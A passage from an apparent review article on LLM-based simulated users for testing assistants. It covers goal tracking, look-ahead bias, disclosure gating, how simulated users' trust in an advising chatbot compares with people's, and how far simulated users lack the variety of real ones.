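Prompted simulators failed on roughly 10% to 40% of these parts, depending on the model and the tasks. The best simulator, Llama 3.3 70B, completed or attempted at least 97.9% of tasks on all three test sets, but followed the rules for the user's behaviour only 31.0% to 65.6% of the time. The researchers also read about 50 conversations with two smaller models. A third of the failures were confusions, such as returning an item that the user was supposed to exchange. Another 23% were contradictions, such as inventing credit card details for a user who didn't have them available.

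Showing the simulator the status of its goal before each message raised average success by up to 5.4 percentage points. Fine-tuning on conversations produced this way raised success by up to 11.0 points over the original model, and adding reinforcement learning increased that gain to up to 14.1 points. Qwen 2.5 7B gained the most, rising from 61.3% to 75.4% on tourist bookings, but it gained only 1.2 points on shop tasks. The reward and the score were based on the same kind of tracking, which may inflate the trained models' scores. Human annotators agreed with 85.7% of the tracker's statuses, and with 72.7% of those for behavioural rules.

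The tracker has no status for a goal the user has revised for a good reason. In the paper's opening example, a simulated customer wrongly accepts a refund as store credit. A real customer might accept store credit after hearing that a card refund takes three weeks, and the tracker would count that as a failure too.

### A stack that a language model edits

*ARGUS* brings back the stack used in the original agenda-based simulators. GPT-5.1 first turns the written goal into a list of tasks, with any conditions attached. At each turn, a language model chooses one or more of four operations, and a program applies them to the stack. The model then writes the user's message from the updated stack.

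| Operation | When the model should use it | In the Lisbon booking |
|---|---|---|
| Push | Something new has to come first | The assistant asks for a passport number, so "give passport number" goes on top of "book flight" |
| Pop | The top item is finished | The user has given the number |
| Modify | A reply meets a condition in the goal | Friday is full, and the goal says to take Saturday in that case |
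| Wait | The reply changes nothing | "One moment while I check" |

An LLM judge scored how faithfully each simulated user followed its instructions. With the largest Qwen3 model as the simulator, switching from an ordinary prompt to ARGUS raised the score from 73.1 to 91.3 on shop tasks, from 75.1 to 87.0 on airline tasks, and from 88.4 to 91.5 on tourist bookings. But on the bookings, ARGUS slightly lowered the score for three of the six models tested. A version of ARGUS trained into an eight-billion-parameter model scored 85.8 on shop tasks, so the method doesn't depend on a very large model.

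The stack was better at preserving a goal than at changing it at the right moment. On shop tasks, users left part of the goal unfinished in 10.6% of conversations, compared with 18.3% to 21.0% for the five alternatives. They mishandled a condition in 11.7%, compared with 12.6% to 14.7% for the alternatives. The design lets a reply change a task only through conditions that someone has written in advance. If the assistant mentions an unexpectedly cheap Saturday fare and the goal has no condition about price, the fare can't change the task.

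Losing track of a goal can also make the assistant look better. With the alternatives to ARGUS, the simulated user had broken at least one rule in 48.1% to 60.6% of the conversations in which the assistant succeeded, sometimes by dropping a demand when the assistant struggled. With ARGUS, the share was 33.6%.

### Rules that decide and a model that writes

ARGUS uses a language model to choose the operation, whereas *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed rules. A first call to a language model identifies what the assistant asked, what it got wrong and what is still missing. The rules, applied in a set order of priority, then determine the user's next move, such as correcting a mistake, supplying a fact, pointing out a contradiction or moving on. A second call puts the move into words. A developer can therefore check why the user made a move without interpreting the wording.

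These users do react to the assistant. Chen, Li and colleagues took scenarios that one assistant had passed and another had failed, and replayed to the second assistant the user messages from the first one's run. The second assistant then passed 45.8% of the time. When they replayed to an assistant the user messages from its own earlier run, its result changed only 3.6% of the time.

The user's goals still follow a sequence of stages that the scenario's author wrote. The assistant's replies can affect when the user reaches the next stage, but can't lead the user to a goal the author did not foresee. In the "goal shift" scenarios, the user moves on to the details of carrying out a decision before settling it, and a good assistant should return to the decision. The nine assistants tested passed only 25% of these scenarios on average.

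Other tests script the changes more tightly. In *AgentChangeBench* (2025), the simulated user works through a list of goals in order, such as proving their identity, reviewing transactions and disputing one. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang and colleagues fix every addition, deletion and replacement before the first message. Scores averaged 0.469 with these changes and 0.734 in conversations of the same length without them. Such scripts can test whether an assistant adapts to changes, but they can't show whether a real user would have changed their mind with that assistant.

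### Intents written in hindsight

People change their goals during real conversations, but the training of fine-tuned simulators commonly hides those changes. This happens because the intent given to the simulator is often a summary of the whole finished conversation, as it is for UserLM.

A real traveller might ask for a Friday flight, learn that Saturday is much cheaper and switch. A summary of the conversation might then say that the user wants a cheap weekend flight to Lisbon. In training, the simulator receives this intent before the first message, so a change that the assistant caused looks like something the user wanted from the start. If a developer then tests an assistant that never mentions Saturday's fare, the simulated user may ask for Saturday anyway. Leaving details out of the summary, as Naous and colleagues did, reduces the problem, but even "flexible about dates" may describe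 the traveller only after the assistant's reply.

*Controllable User Simulation* calls this look-ahead bias and gives an example. An assistant recommends one of two products. People buy the first product 80% of the time when it is recommended, and the second 20%. In the logs, the assistant recommended each equally often, so half the conversations ended in a purchase. A developer labels each conversation "buys" or "leaves" and trains a simulator on the labels.

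A new assistant always recommends the better product. Real people would now buy 80% of the time, but the simulated users still buy 50% of the time, because the developer assigns the labels in the old proportions and the label settles the outcome. In general, each reply from the assistant multiplies the simulated probability of a conversation, relative to the real one, by

P(label | conversation before the reply) / P(label | conversation including the reply)

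where both probabilities come from the old logs. Here the factor is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. If the assistant's replies have no effect on the label, as with the user's home city, every factor is 1 and there is no bias.

The paper also tested the label "ends frustrated" with four shopping assistants that were not part of the simulator's training. With this label, between 75% and 78% of the simulated users became frustrated with each assistant, compared with 8% to 13% of real shoppers, so the simulated frustration rates did not distinguish a good assistant from a bad one.

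### A running record of the user's state

One remedy in *Controllable User Simulation* is to describe the user's state one message at a time. A language model reads each training conversation only up to a given message and notes the user's emotion, mental effort and implicit intent in a few words each. The simulator learns to write such a note before each message. For the Lisbon traveller, the note could be "wants Friday" at first and "considering Saturday" after the assistant mentions the fare. HumanLM also writes a goal before each message, but the goal applies only to that message.

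The running record brought conversations closer to their real length but did little to make simulated users refine their requests as often as people do. Conversations lasted 4.8 turns with the running record, 7.4 with a summary of the whole conversation, and 4.3 with real users. Real users gradually refined their requests in 48.4% of the WildChat conversations, compared with 30.2% for simulated users with a running record, 28.7% for those with the summary, and 32.3% for those with neither.

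In a test with people shopping for shoes, real shoppers using a terse assistant that was new to the simulator refined their requests in 41.3% of conversations. The simulator did so in 8.8% when given one label based on the whole conversation, 24.8% when given a running record, and 40.9% when also given the assistant's instructions. The researchers checked the predicted emotions against what shoppers reported, but not the intents, so the notes about goals could be wrong even when the behaviour looks right.

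A developer who wants more control can set the user's starting state and a rule for how it changes. In one experiment, a rule made users impatient, and 38.6% became frustrated with a dry, wordy assistant, compared with 9.8% with a sympathetic one. A similar rule could make the traveller change the date to save £100, but the experiment covered only frustration.

### A goal that the assistant's question can change

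In the benchmark Drift-Bench++ (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Oracle Communication*), a question from the assistant can prompt the user to change goals. The benchmark links each task to other valid versions of it, such as the same flight on another day. If the assistant asks about the day, the user switches to one of these versions with some probability. The user doesn't announce the whole change, so the assistant has to find out by asking. The user's goal can also change as their patience runs down. To avoid penalising assistants that ask a lot, the benchmark limits the number of opportunities for a change.

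This captures how a question can make someone reconsider. But the question's topic triggers the change, so asking "Which day?" can change the user's mind as easily as a good argument for Saturday.

| Simulator | Where the goal comes from | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| UserLM | A summary of the finished conversation | Nothing, since earlier changes are already in the summary |
| *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* | A written task | Nothing, since a change counts as an error |
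| *ARGUS* | A written task | Replies that meet a prepared condition |
| *TurnFlow* | A written series of stages | Reaching the next stage |
| Drift-Bench++ | A set of linked tasks | A question on the right topic, or falling patience |
| Running record in *Controllable User Simulation* | The conversation so far | Any reply, as far as the simulator has learned how people react |

Only the running record does not limit in advance how a user's goals can change. It is also the hardest to check, because there is no written goal to compare it with.

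### Information that the assistant has to earn

A user may also seem to change their goal when they are only revealing more of it. The Lisbon traveller might first ask for a Friday flight, and only later admit that it is for a funeral and that they dread seeing their family. Disclosure gating makes such admissions depend on how the assistant behaves. *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) sets out the rules behind the simulator in *CompanionBench* (2026), a test of chatbots that offer emotional companionship.

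Each simulated user has a list of things they might say, sorted into surface facts, feelings and deep vulnerabilities. A hidden level from 0 to 4 determines which of them the user may reveal:

- At levels 0 and 1, the user shares only surface facts.
- An accurate reflection of the user's feelings, without judgement or advice, raises the level to 2 and makes feelings available. Keeping this up for at least two exchanges in a row raises it to 3.
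- If the assistant then responds well to a disclosed feeling, the level reaches 4 and the user may reveal deep vulnerabilities.
- Judging or lecturing lowers the level by one and makes the user guarded.

The user may still keep quiet at any level, so the assistant can't collect the whole list just by working through the steps. It seems odd that a bland reply at level 4 drops the user to level 1, while a lecture drops them only to level 3.

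Liu, He and colleagues measured whether users disclosed more to a considerate assistant than to one that provoked them. On their scale, 0 means no difference and 1 means every user shared feelings or more with the considerate assistant but only surface facts with the other. In English, an untrained model scored 0.14 and a trained simulator 0.68. In Chinese, a simulator trained only on real conversations scored 0.08, and one trained only on conversations generated under the rules scored 0.61. The simulator trained on real conversations had few examples of good assistant behaviour to learn from, since raters judged the assistant's behaviour good in only 2.28% of the real conversations they rated.

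In a separate set of real conversations, people shared deeper material more often after a gate would have opened. But once separate judge calls assessed the person and the assistant, the gates no longer reliably predicted how deep a person eventually went. The evidence is therefore stronger for the order in which people disclose things than for how much they disclose.

Gating partly avoids the hindsight problem, because the list exists before each generated conversation starts and the assistant's behaviour determines how much of it the user reveals. The list stays fixed, however, so the assistant can draw out why the traveller is going to Lisbon but can't give them a new reason to go.

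### How often people revise their goals

To judge whether simulated users change their goals too rarely, a developer would need to know how often real users do. The available figures don't measure this directly. Gradual refinement appears in 48.4% of WildChat conversations, but that includes people who only added detail. Zhang, Chao and colleagues examined 16,596 real sessions with an AI agent and found a mismatch between request and intent in 23.7% of those on which two LLM judges agreed. A mismatch can arise because the user expressed an unchanged goal badly.

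*On the Prospects of Dynamic LLM Conversations in Software Development* (2026) compares people's messages with the intention they had stated. In 27% to 38% of conversations, depending on the version of the assistant, more than half of the messages departed from that intention. The departure usually began with the second message. People most often switched to asking about the programming language, possibly because they needed to understand the code they had just received. Some may also have described their intention poorly at the start.

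How often users revise their goals appears to depend heavily on the assistant. Among the shoe shoppers in *Controllable User Simulation*, the share of conversations with gradual refinement ranged from 8% with an assistant designed as a "patient guide" to 51% with a "hesitant" one. A single rate of goal revision, even an accurate one, would therefore be a poor target for a simulator that has to work with new assistants. Researchers would need to know what people wanted before and after each reply, and the users' own explanations in ThoughtTrace might provide some of that information.

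## Does a simulated user's trust rise and fall as a person's does?

People rely less on an assistant that keeps making mistakes, but only if they find out. No published study appears to have given simulated and real users the same series of good and bad answers, so whether simulated users behave this way is unknown. The nearest evidence comes from studies of language models that made single decisions or weren't asked to play a user. These models often relied on advice far more or far less than people do.

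### Five conversations with the same assistant

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave people 30 questions about science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers. The questions were hard enough that people got only about half right. Each person then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot and answered them again. The chatbot argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned it, and its instructions allowed it to lie.

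In the first four conversations, the chatbot was either always right, right half the time, or always wrong. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the person's original answer. The table shows how often people then switched to the chatbot's answer.

| People | Learned the right answer after each conversation | Confidence in their own fifth answer | Chatbot always right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
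|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 123 | Yes | Low | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 128 | No | Low | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 106 | Yes | High | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| 97 | No | High | 38% | Not tested | 48% |
| 140 | Yes | High | 90% | 55% | Not tested |

The groups of 106 and 97 belong to an experiment with 420 people, and the group of 140 to one with 386. People relied on the chatbot according to its record only when they learned the right answers. Otherwise, four wrong answers in a row made no measurable difference. (The gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance.)

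Even with feedback, 61% of people who were unsure of their answer followed a chatbot that had just been wrong four times. Jones and colleagues put the rate expected by chance at about 40%. When people had been confident and right, the always-wrong chatbot changed 21% of their answers, which was not significantly more than chance.

People without feedback sometimes resisted a false claim. In the first two experiments, before the chatbot had a track record, people who disagreed with it changed their minds to agree with it 84% of the time when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. But their doubts didn't carry over to the fifth conversation.

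Trust in the chatbot also started high. In the last experiment, people accepted its answer in 83% of first disagreements, compared with 50% when another participant played the adviser. Jones and colleagues conclude that people mostly lose trust in a chatbot rather than build it up. There was some sign that trust could also grow. In a comparison that allowed for how often the chatbot was right, a perfect record raised acceptance from 74% to 90%, although the effect was weaker with a different starting figure. A perfect record made almost no difference for human advisers, whose final answer people accepted 51% of the time, compared with 45% when the adviser had been right half the time.

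### Reported trust and actual reliance

Asking users how much they trust an assistant may reveal little about whether they will follow it. Among people who received no feedback, those with the always-wrong chatbot gave it a higher rating for mistakes (4.0 on a seven-point scale) than those with the always-right chatbot gave theirs (3.0), but the two groups followed their chatbots equally often.

People who received feedback knew that the always-wrong chatbot was unreliable, but not why. They rated honest error and deliberate deception almost equally likely, at 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7. A simulated user's written state can record a precise reason for distrust, such as carelessness about film certificates, which real users may not have.

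Reported trust again did not match behaviour in a study of charitable giving. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people how they would split a £97 prize from a real lottery between themselves and a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with GPT-5.5, some with another person and some with nobody. After exclusions, the study had 572 participants, including the human advisers.

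People rated the AI 0.92 standard deviations more trustworthy than the human advisers. But the average donation was £25.80 after advice from the AI, £28.30 after advice from a person and £30.40 with no advice, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

This doesn't show that people ignored the adviser they trusted more. When advisers suggested an amount, the AI's suggestions averaged £36.70 and the humans' £35.90, so people would have donated about the same amount whichever they followed. Jones and colleagues' experiments are better evidence of a gap between trust and reliance, because their chatbot always disagreed with the person in the final conversation.

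Self-reports also differ from observed behaviour. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), a study with 2,302 participants, 75% of those who had discussed a personal problem with GPT-4o later reported following its advice. Someone who takes advice about a career or a relationship may wait months to find out whether it was good, and may never know for certain, so their position is closer to that of the people who received no feedback.

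### Models standing in for people

Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, come closest to a direct test. They used an earlier human study, Rel-A.I., in which people saw the beginning of an AI's answer, worded with strong, moderate or weak certainty. People then chose whether to use the completed answer or look the question up themselves. Wang and Hu gave the same choice to language models standing in for the users. The main prompt did not assign the models a persona.

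For questions about college mathematics, the share of decisions to rely on the AI was:

| Certainty of the wording | People | Qwen 7B | Mistral 7B | Phi 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 90.1% | 5.2% | 9.9% | 94.8% |
| Moderate | 58.5% | 9.2% | 3.3% | 94.8% |
| Weak | 14.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 83.3% |

Qwen and Mistral almost always looked the answer up, while Phi almost always relied on the AI. People changed their behaviour with the wording much more than any of these models did.

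Larger models did better in a second version of the test, which measured how likely each model was to choose either option. The most accurate, Mistral Small, was off by an average of 22.5 percentage points across five subjects and three levels of certainty. Predicting people's overall average every time would have been off by 27.2 points. Predicting their average for each level of certainty, regardless of subject, would have been off by 3.2 points. Both predictions had an advantage because they were calculated from the human results. Qwen 72B put the 15 conditions in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.87, but its rates were off by 30.9 points.

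The human results come from only 50 people, and the models all date from 2024, so newer ones may do better. Each decision was also separate from the others, so the experiment tests a simulated user's initial reliance on an assistant but not how that reliance changes with experience.

Older evidence that models can reproduce trust comes from *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which had models simulate people in trust games. In these games, a player decides how much money to give someone who may return some of it. GPT-4's behaviour closely matched people's. But sending money to a stranger tests whether a player expects generosity, whereas a user mainly needs to judge whether an assistant is competent. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) calls the inference from trust games to human trust in general a heuristic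 argument, because it assumes that a model that resembles people in one setting will also resemble them in a related one.

Maier and colleagues' donation study gives a reason to doubt that assumption. They asked GPT-5.5 to make the participant's decision, and it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. When it advised real people, its suggestions were close to those of human advisers. A model that seems realistic in conversation can therefore still make quite unrealistic decisions when it acts as the user.

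### Models acting as themselves

In most other experiments, the model receives advice as itself rather than playing a person. The role can change the result, since Guler et al. (2025) found that ChatGPT showed more human biases when told to play a human and behaved more consistently when told to act as an AI. Results for models acting as themselves therefore suggest faults to look for in simulated users, but don't prove that simulated users have them.

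One such fault is accepting suggestions that carry no information. In *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, models and people chose between baskets of prizes and could pay to reveal what the prizes were worth. People accepted a random suggestion made early in the game 35% of the time, and many of the models did so much more often, according to PsyPost's *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans*. People kept a default basket about 88% of the time, while several models kept it 99% to 100% of the time. Showing the models examples of human choices did not reliably fix this.

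Models can also recognise bad advice and still be swayed by it. In *Under the Influence* (2026), models rated actions that an adviser had recommended, on a scale from −1 (would defeat the task) to 1 (would complete it). Their ratings averaged −0.47 for harmful advice and 0.54 for helpful advice, but both kinds of adviser could influence what the models did. The people who noticed the chatbot's mistakes also followed it anyway, though the causes may differ, because those people did not know the right answers, while the models could tell which actions were harmful when asked.

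Some models seem to favour advice from machines. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, showed models the past performance of a human expert and an algorithm, and had them bet on one. The models chose the algorithm disproportionately often, even when it had done worse. This contradicted the trust they had expressed when asked directly. In *Human aversion?* (2025), a model that combined human and algorithmic predictions also gave too little weight to the human ones. A simulated user built on such a model might trust an AI assistant too readily after it makes mistakes.

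The strongest current models can be very good at deciding whom to rely on. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested seven models on 324 scenarios with an unreliable partner. At three points in each scenario, the model chose an action such as delegating the work, paying to check it or helping the partner. Each scenario fully specified the rules and costs, so the researchers could calculate the best choice each time. GPT-5.6 Sol chose correctly at all three points in 96.9% of scenarios, compared with 56.5% for the weakest model, Qwen3.8 27B.

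The other models often bought more protection than they needed. In one scenario, a test cost 0.30 and reduced the expected loss by only 0.046, yet six of the seven models paid for it. In another, the cheapest policy was to keep a basic contract if the partner succeeded and switch to a stricter one if it failed. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 chose the stricter contract even after a success, and a still stricter one after a failure. Both were right to be more cautious after a failure, but they were too cautious in both cases.

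Chu and Huang did not compare the models with people. Good judgement could make a simulated user less realistic, because a user who reasoned like Sol would probably stop following a chatbot after four wrong answers, but many real people kept following it.

### Trust as a single number

A much simpler user model represents trust as one number. *AI-supported clinical decision-making*, for example, gives each simulated doctor a baseline level of trust in an AI's predictions. One version also adjusts this trust according to the AI's confidence.

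Researchers can measure a person's trust as a number when the advice is numerical. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 89 people estimated a quantity, saw a machine's recommendation and estimated again. A person's trust is the fraction of the distance from their first estimate to the recommendation that they move when they estimate again. This fraction is like the weight on the assistant's claim in the film example.

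To make trust depend on experience, the modeller can update it whenever the user learns whether an answer was right. Let T be the probability that the user follows the assistant:

- after a right answer, T becomes T + g(1 − T)
- after a wrong answer, T becomes T − lT

The constants g and l set how quickly the user gains and loses trust. Their values, and the starting value of T, can come from Jones and colleagues' results. People without feedback followed the chatbot about 89% of the time, so T starts at 0.89. Setting g = 0.18 and l = 0.09 then reproduces the final figures of 95% and 61% for people who got feedback.

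| Answers the user has checked | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All right | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Right, wrong, right, wrong | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| All wrong | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.61 |

The constants were chosen without using the half-right group's results, so those results provide a small test of the rule. The rule predicts 80%, averaged over the six possible orders of two right and two wrong answers, and the real figure was also 80%. The exact match is partly luck, because the group had only 44 people and its true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower. Still, two constants and a starting value describe all six results for people with low confidence quite well.

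Another result from Jones and colleagues supports the simple rule. Some people had no conversation and saw only a message stating the assistant's answer. With feedback, they accepted 25% of final answers from a source that was always right and 6% from one that was always wrong. The effect of the source's record on the odds of acceptance did not differ significantly from its effect in conversations, so people may largely have been learning whether the source was usually right.

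The rule fails when the record is the same but something else differs. People followed an always-right chatbot 95% of the time when they were unsure of their own answer and 67% when they were confident. Human advisers gained little from a perfect record. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018), people who received feedback gave their lowest trust ratings to an adviser who shared their biases and their highest to one with the opposite bias. Their ratings followed how much useful information each adviser provided rather than simple accuracy. A modeller would need extra numbers for the user's confidence, the type of adviser and shared bias.

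### An experiment with real and simulated users

Jones and colleagues' design could test whether a simulated user predicts people's reliance better than the one-number rule does. Each person would answer the questions and then talk to an assistant that was always right, right half the time or always wrong, with or without feedback. A simulated user would receive that person's original answers and confidence, then separately discuss the same questions with the same assistant. The researchers would record after each conversation whether the real and simulated users followed the assistant, and ask both at the end how much they trusted it.

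Researchers would fit the one-number rule to half of the people and use it to predict the other half. For a fair comparison, they would run each simulated user several times to turn its yes-or-no choices into a probability. Suppose the rule gives a person a 0.78 chance of following the assistant, and the simulated version of that person follows it in six runs out of ten. If the real person follows it, the squared errors are (1 − 0.78)² ≈ 0.05 for the rule and (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 for the simulated user. If the person doesn't, the errors are 0.78² ≈ 0.61 and 0.6² = 0.36. The method with the lower average error across people is the better predictor.

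The groups without feedback would be the hardest for a simulated user to match. A language model may already know the answers to questions that people get wrong half the time. If it reacted mainly to whether the assistant was right, as the simulated users in Huang's study did, it would soon distrust an assistant that was always wrong. Real people kept following that assistant 89% of the time.

The researchers could also usefully examine each decision separately. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) compared people with models that made repeated choices and saw the results, without playing the role of a person. Both gave too little weight to rare events, but for very different reasons. A simulated user could likewise end with the right level of trust after reacting to each mistake in the wrong way. *Noise, Adaptation, and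 Strategy* (2025) found that models' decisions vary less than people's even when the models receive records of human decisions, so the researchers should compare how much reliance varies as well as its average.

A further condition could test whether the reasons in a simulated user's written state help predict what people do. The assistant would be right about physics and wrong about probability, and the last question would come from one of the two subjects. The one-number rule predicts the same reliance on the assistant for both. If people followed the assistant more often on physics, a simulated user who had noted which subject the mistakes were in could predict this without a separate trust score for each subject.

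## Are simulated users too much alike?

Simulated users vary less than real users and often behave in ways that few real users would. Adding personas to the prompt does little to fix this. Drawing behaviour at random from records of real users has worked better, at least when the test users came from the same source as the records.

### Why matching the average is not enough

Suppose a user's patience is the number of turns they will sit through before giving up. Here are ten real and ten simulated users, all invented:

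| | Turns each user will tolerate | Average | Left at turn 3 | Left at turn 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 4, 8, 9, 10, 12 | 5 | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Simulated | 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6 | 5 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The last two columns count the users still in the conversation. An assistant that needs three turns keeps every simulated user but loses half of the real ones. One that needs seven turns loses every simulated user but only one more real user than the three-turn assistant. A developer who relied on the simulated users would therefore misjudge both assistants, even though the simulated and real users have the same average.

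Simulated people are often too much alike. In *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?*, Qiu, Brisebois and Sun (2025) used a task in which 106 people had a minute to name words beginning with F. Each model then played all 106 people, prompted with each person's age, education and number of correct words. The people together named 476 different words. The most varied model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gave almost as many answers in total but only 226 different words, and several newer models gave fewer than 80 different words.

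Language models' ratings also vary less than people's. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) collected moral judgements of short scenarios. For a scenario about someone who always pays off debts before buying things for themselves, the standard deviation was 1.46 for people's ratings and 0.14 for GPT-4o mini's.

Researchers don't always check whether simulated people vary as much as real ones. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, reviewed 21 studies that used language models to simulate groups of people. Fourteen compared the results with human data. All of these checked the average, but only nine checked the spread, and seven of those nine found less variety among the simulated people than among real ones.

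### Comparing two populations of users

Patience is a single number, but users of an assistant differ in many ways at once. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, developed a way to compare whole populations. They took 5,000 WildChat conversations in which the user wanted code and 5,000 in which the user wanted a piece of writing. Each simulator received the goal of every conversation, but no persona, and pursued it with a new assistant. The comparison then has four steps:

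1. A language model describes the user's behaviour in each conversation under six headings: requests, responses to the assistant, background information, communication style, and two standard ways of classifying dialogue acts. The descriptions leave out the topic.
2. A second model turns each description into a list of 1,024 numbers, so that similar descriptions get similar numbers.
3. A clustering algorithm sorts the real and simulated conversations together into 500 groups, or clusters.
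4. A program compares the share of real conversations in each cluster with the share of simulated ones.

The main measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P is the real share of a cluster, Q the simulated share and M the average of the two, the divergence is

½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M)

where Σ adds up the clusters. It is 0 if the two populations are identical and about 0.69 if they have no cluster in common.

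Suppose there are only two clusters, terse users and chatty users, and that 80% of real users are terse while 80% of simulated users are chatty. M is 0.5 for both clusters, so the real users' sum is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.376 − 0.183 = 0.193. The simulated users' sum is the same, so the divergence is 0.193. It would be about 0.41 if the shares were 92% and 8% instead.

Mehri and colleagues checked that the clusters were meaningful by showing 15 people sets of three descriptions, two from one cluster and one from another. The participants picked the odd one out 86.7% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The ranking of simulators also stayed much the same when the researchers changed the embedding model, the clustering method or the number of clusters, which ranged from 50 to 2,000.

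### Results for 24 simulators

The table shows how far some of the 24 simulators diverge from real users. For the first row, Mehri and colleagues matched each conversation with one by a different person who had a similar goal.

| Compared with real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| HumanLM (one version) | 0.247 | 0.531 |
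| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| UserLM | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.423 | 0.608 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.469 | 0.615 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.608 | 0.660 |

With this many conversations and clusters, two random samples from one population would have a divergence of roughly 0.025 by chance alone, and the two sets of real users were about that close. Even the best simulators had much larger divergences. On coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro's divergence was larger than in the example where four-fifths of one population was terse and four-fifths of the other was chatty. UserLM came closest on writing, but its training data overlap with the test conversations, which may have helped it.

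Larger models were not reliably closer to people. The divergence fell steadily with size in the Gemma family (from 0.435 to 0.297 on coding) and in OpenAI's open models. But the small Llama model did better than the large one, and Qwen3.5 with 35 billion parameters did no better than the version with 4 billion.

The simulators reproduced what users ask for more accurately than how they talk. On coding, GPT-5.4's divergence was 0.163 for requests alone and 0.417 for communication style alone.

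Differences between the simulators and real people may not explain the whole gap. The real users talked to older chatbots than the simulated users did, so they may have had more mistakes to complain about. The summaries of the real users' goals also left out context that those users had.

### Missed and invented behaviour

A simulator can be wrong because it misses things that people do, or because it invents things that people rarely do. Borrowing terms from the evaluation of image generators, Mehri and colleagues call the first fault low recall and the second low precision. They measure each with a one-sided version of the divergence:

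- missed behaviour: Σ P ln(P/Q), which is large when people often do something that the simulator rarely does
- invented behaviour: Σ Q ln(Q/P), which is large when the simulator often does something that people rarely do

Most simulators missed behaviour and invented behaviour to a similar degree. On coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.260 for missed behaviour and 0.256 for invented behaviour. UserLM scored higher for invented behaviour (0.388) than for missed behaviour (0.328).

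Mehri and colleagues looked for terms distinctive of each kind of cluster when Gemini simulated users on coding tasks. The simulated users asked for alternatives, rejected proposed solutions and pointed out errors about as often as people did. They seldom wrote the terse commands of someone who treats the assistant as a tool. They thanked the assistant, greeted it, said goodbye and expressed enthusiasm more often than people did. A developer who tests only with such users could release an assistant that misreads terse commands.

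Coverage measures more directly than divergence whether simulated users are too alike, because divergence is also large when simulated users vary in ways that people don't. Coverage is the share of the clusters containing real users that also contain at least one simulated user. *Mine, Sample, Render* (Triaridis, Sharp and Jojic, 2026) repeated the coding comparison with different models and a different assistant. With a plain prompt, GPT-5.5 covered 63% of the real users' clusters and GPT-4o covered 30%.

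### Is training to predict text the cause?

Wu, Peng and colleagues argue that language models behave like an "average persona" because training rewards them for predicting likely text, which favours common expressions over rare ones.

This can't be the whole explanation, because training a model to predict users' replies rewards it for keeping the less common ones. Suppose 70% of users would reply tersely at some point in a conversation, and a model gives a terse reply probability q. Its average score in training is 0.7 ln q + 0.3 ln(1 − q), which is highest when q is 0.7. A model that always predicted a terse reply would be penalised heavily for the other 30%. The simulated users should therefore include the minority, provided that the model has enough examples to learn from and that developers sample its replies instead of always taking the most likely one. Rare behaviour may still be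 reproduced poorly, because there are few examples of it.

UserLM, which learned to predict users' messages in this way, was also the closest of the 24 simulators on writing. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that predicting text is the main problem, even allowing for the overlap in UserLM's data.

### Is it the training that makes assistants agreeable?

The gratitude and enthusiasm that Gemini added are what one would expect from training that rewards a model for being agreeable.

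Mehri and colleagues tested this directly by comparing Qwen3.5 4B with its base version, which has no assistant training. On writing, the divergence was 0.609 for Qwen3.5 4B and 0.557 for the base version. The difference is in the expected direction, but most of the gap to real users remains, and the result comes from one small model on one task.

Researchers disagree about how much base models help. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* argues that much current research tries to work around problems that a base model would avoid, and cites Lyman et al. (2025) as evidence that base models behave more like people. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe the same study's results as mixed. They add that base models are awkward to direct. For example, a base model given the opening of a survey may continue it with more questions instead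 of answering as a respondent.

### Is it one model playing everyone?

When a single model simulates a thousand users, all of them draw on the same knowledge and habits. If this were the main reason simulated users are alike, a developer could largely fix the problem by using several models.

Mehri and colleagues tried this by choosing one of two simulators at random for each conversation. The table shows the divergence from real users:

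| Pair | Task | Better simulator alone | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
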